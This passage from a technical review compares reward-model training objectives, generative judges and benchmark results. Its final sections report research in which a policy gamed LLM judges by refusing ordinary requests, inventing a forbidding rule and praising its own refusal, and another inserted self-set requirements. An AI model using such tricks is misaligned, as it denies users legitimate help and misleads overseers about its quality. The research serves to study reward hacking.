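The implicit reward models did worst on all four UltraFeedback tests, but most of the gap was already there on the original test answers. Paraphrasing lowered their scores by 6.7 points and the reward heads' scores by 6.5, and translation lowered the reward heads' scores more than the implicit models'. Razin and colleagues argue that the gap on the original answers fits their theory, because new answers in the same style as the training data also use different words. This gap is weaker evidence than the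 near-total failure on paraphrases in the small experiment.

After training on mathematics, reward heads and implicit reward models both reached 97% on held-out pairs from RewardMATH. On RewardBench's mathematics questions, however, the reward heads scored 98.8% and the implicit reward models 51.5%.

After training on chat, though, the implicit reward models did much better than the reward heads on the same mathematics questions, and better on code. The theory doesn't explain this advantage. One possible cause on the mathematics questions is that right and wrong answers are formatted differently, which could help or mislead a model that is sensitive to particular tokens.

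The reward heads and implicit reward models in these experiments were trained from the same starting networks, with the same labels and pairwise loss. Both ranked over 99% of their training pairs correctly, so training accuracy did not show how differently they would generalise. The loss specifies which score gaps should widen, but the way the model computes its score determines how training changes the scores of all other answers. A loss that works well in DPO may therefore not help a reward head. This caution applies to Chittepu and colleagues' margins, which they tested only in DPO.

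These experiments measured ranking accuracy and involved no policy training. The reward heads also had wider score gaps relative to the overall spread of their scores, which should speed up reinforcement learning.

### Two objectives for written judgments

A generative reward model expresses its assessment in text. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes models that use the probability of a token such as "Yes" from those that write a critique. The second kind typically explains its reasoning before giving a score or naming the better answer. (Yang and colleagues' GRM is neither, despite its initials, because it uses text prediction only to regularise the hidden state beneath an ordinary reward head.)

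*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry reward models, which don't reason about each case, tend to learn surface correlations with the labels. Writing a critique could help by making the model check facts or solve the problem before it gives a verdict. But the model can also reach a verdict from the same surface correlations and write a critique that justifies it, so the training objective still matters.

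The first objective is to imitate reference judgments. For a judgment $j$ of $T$ tokens about answers $y_a$ and $y_b$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(j_t\mid x,y_a,y_b,j_{<t}).$$

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had stronger models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write a justification for each labelled preference. About 8,700 examples were enough for this stage. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead trained DeepSeek-GRM on judgments sampled from existing generative reward models. They kept only the judgments that gave the best answer the highest score. For some samples, they told the model the best answer in advance, but the resulting critiques sometimes skipped the reasoning.

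This loss weights the verdict the same as any other token. A one-token verdict in a 300-token judgment contributes one of 300 terms, so a model can lower its loss a lot by imitating the style of the critique.

The second objective uses reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. The reward model writes its own judgments and, in both RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM, receives 1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't, with a KL penalty. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a lucky guess with bad reasoning gets the same reward as a sound judgment. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes guessing less effective by also rewarding the model for being right in both orders of the two answers, which a random guesser manages only a quarter of the time.

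Rewarding verdicts also treats disputed labels differently from the pairwise loss. If the judge names the labelled answer with probability $p$, its expected reward is $2p-1$, whereas the pairwise loss would be $-\log p$. The gradients with respect to the verdict's log odds then have magnitudes $2p(1-p)$ and $1-p$. At $p=0.5$ both are 0.5. At $p=0.01$, the pairwise gradient is 0.99 and the reward gradient is only 0.02, or about 0.1 after GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The judge therefore learns very little from pairs where it consistently disagrees with the label, which limits the damage from wrong labels but also keeps it from learning much from hard pairs. Training it to imitate reference judgments first can help with hard pairs by making correct verdicts more common.

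A judge can be trained with verdict rewards without seeing both answers together. One version of J1 scores each answer separately from 0 to 10 and is rewarded when the two scores are in the right order, so it needs only ordinary comparisons for training. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) combines written reasoning with a reward head. One model writes the reasoning, and a second reads it with the answers and scores each answer. The scores follow the Plackett-Luce model of rankings, so written reasoning is compatible with the pairwise loss.

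### Accuracy with comparable data

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek made the closest comparison between a reward model that scores by generating text and a pairwise-trained reward head. They trained both from Gemma-2-27B, using as much of the same data as the two formats allowed. The PPE benchmark tests agreement with human preferences from a public chat site and with checkable answers. RMB is another benchmark of answer rankings.

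| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE, preferences | PPE, correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, imitation only | 84.5 | 64.1 | 59.6 | 67.0 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, with reinforcement learning | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| The same, 32 filtered judgments | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

With one judgment per question, the generative model's average was only 1.3 points higher, and the pairwise model was ahead on both parts of PPE. The pairwise model led by 6.9 points on checkable answers, which fits poorly with the argument that written reasoning should help most where correctness matters. The generative model's larger advantage came from sampling 32 judgments and adding up their scores. A reward head gives the same score every time, so it can't benefit from repeated sampling. But the result in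 the last row also relies on a second reward model, an ordinary scalar one, to discard weak judgments.

The other headline comparisons don't isolate the effect of the objective, because the models also differ in data and size. The best RM-R1 model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5 on three benchmarks, compared with 78.8 for the best scalar reward model, which had 70 billion. The RM-R1 model led by 13 points on RM-Bench and trailed by 4 on RewardBench, but it started from a model already trained on 800,000 reasoning examples.

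J1 can be compared more cleanly with EvalPlanner, an earlier generative judge, because both learned from the same 22,000 synthetic pairs. EvalPlanner was trained with two rounds of DPO, and J1 with reinforcement learning on its verdicts. J1 had higher overall PPE accuracy at both model sizes, with 59.8% against 54.1% at 8 billion parameters and 69.6% against 67.9% at 70 billion. This shows that the objective matters for generative judges too, at least for accuracy.

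### Policies trained against written judgments

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested LLM judges under optimisation. The gold judge, a large open model called gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on these scores. Some predicted the score directly. Others first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, then received a reward of $1-(\hat s-s)^2/81$ for predicting $\hat s$ when the gold score was $s$. The direct judges aren't pairwise-trained reward heads, so the experiment tests the effect of reasoning, not of replacing the pairwise loss.

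Every policy trained against a direct judge eventually got a near-maximum score from that judge while its gold score fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. For policies trained against reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, fastest after 700 to 1,000 steps.

Accuracy didn't predict this difference. The 14-billion-parameter direct judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 compared with 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement).

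The rising gold score also came from reward hacking. The researchers read the answers of a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it refused ordinary requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and added text praising its own refusal. It did this consistently in more than 100 answers. The gold judge gave these answers high scores even though its instructions already contained rules against such tricks, and rewriting the instructions didn't help. The tricks also worked on GPT-4.1. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, above several much stronger models.

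This policy would have looked like a success by gold score alone. The reasoning judges may have learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, since judges trained by reinforcement learning alone, without imitating the gold judge's reasoning, led to the usual fall in gold score. Shared training can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 had no part in that training. Researchers have also found that generative judges can reward answers with no real content.

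Judges that compare answers instead of scoring them still have this weakness. *RRC* (2026) builds rewards from a generative model's rankings, on the grounds that such models rank answers better than they score them, and reports more reliable rewards on six benchmarks. But when Liu and colleagues rewarded a policy for winning comparisons judged by a reasoning model, the policy learned to insert extra requirements that its answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as if the user had set them. Training also took about six times as long as with scores, because eight answers need 28 comparisons but only eight scores.
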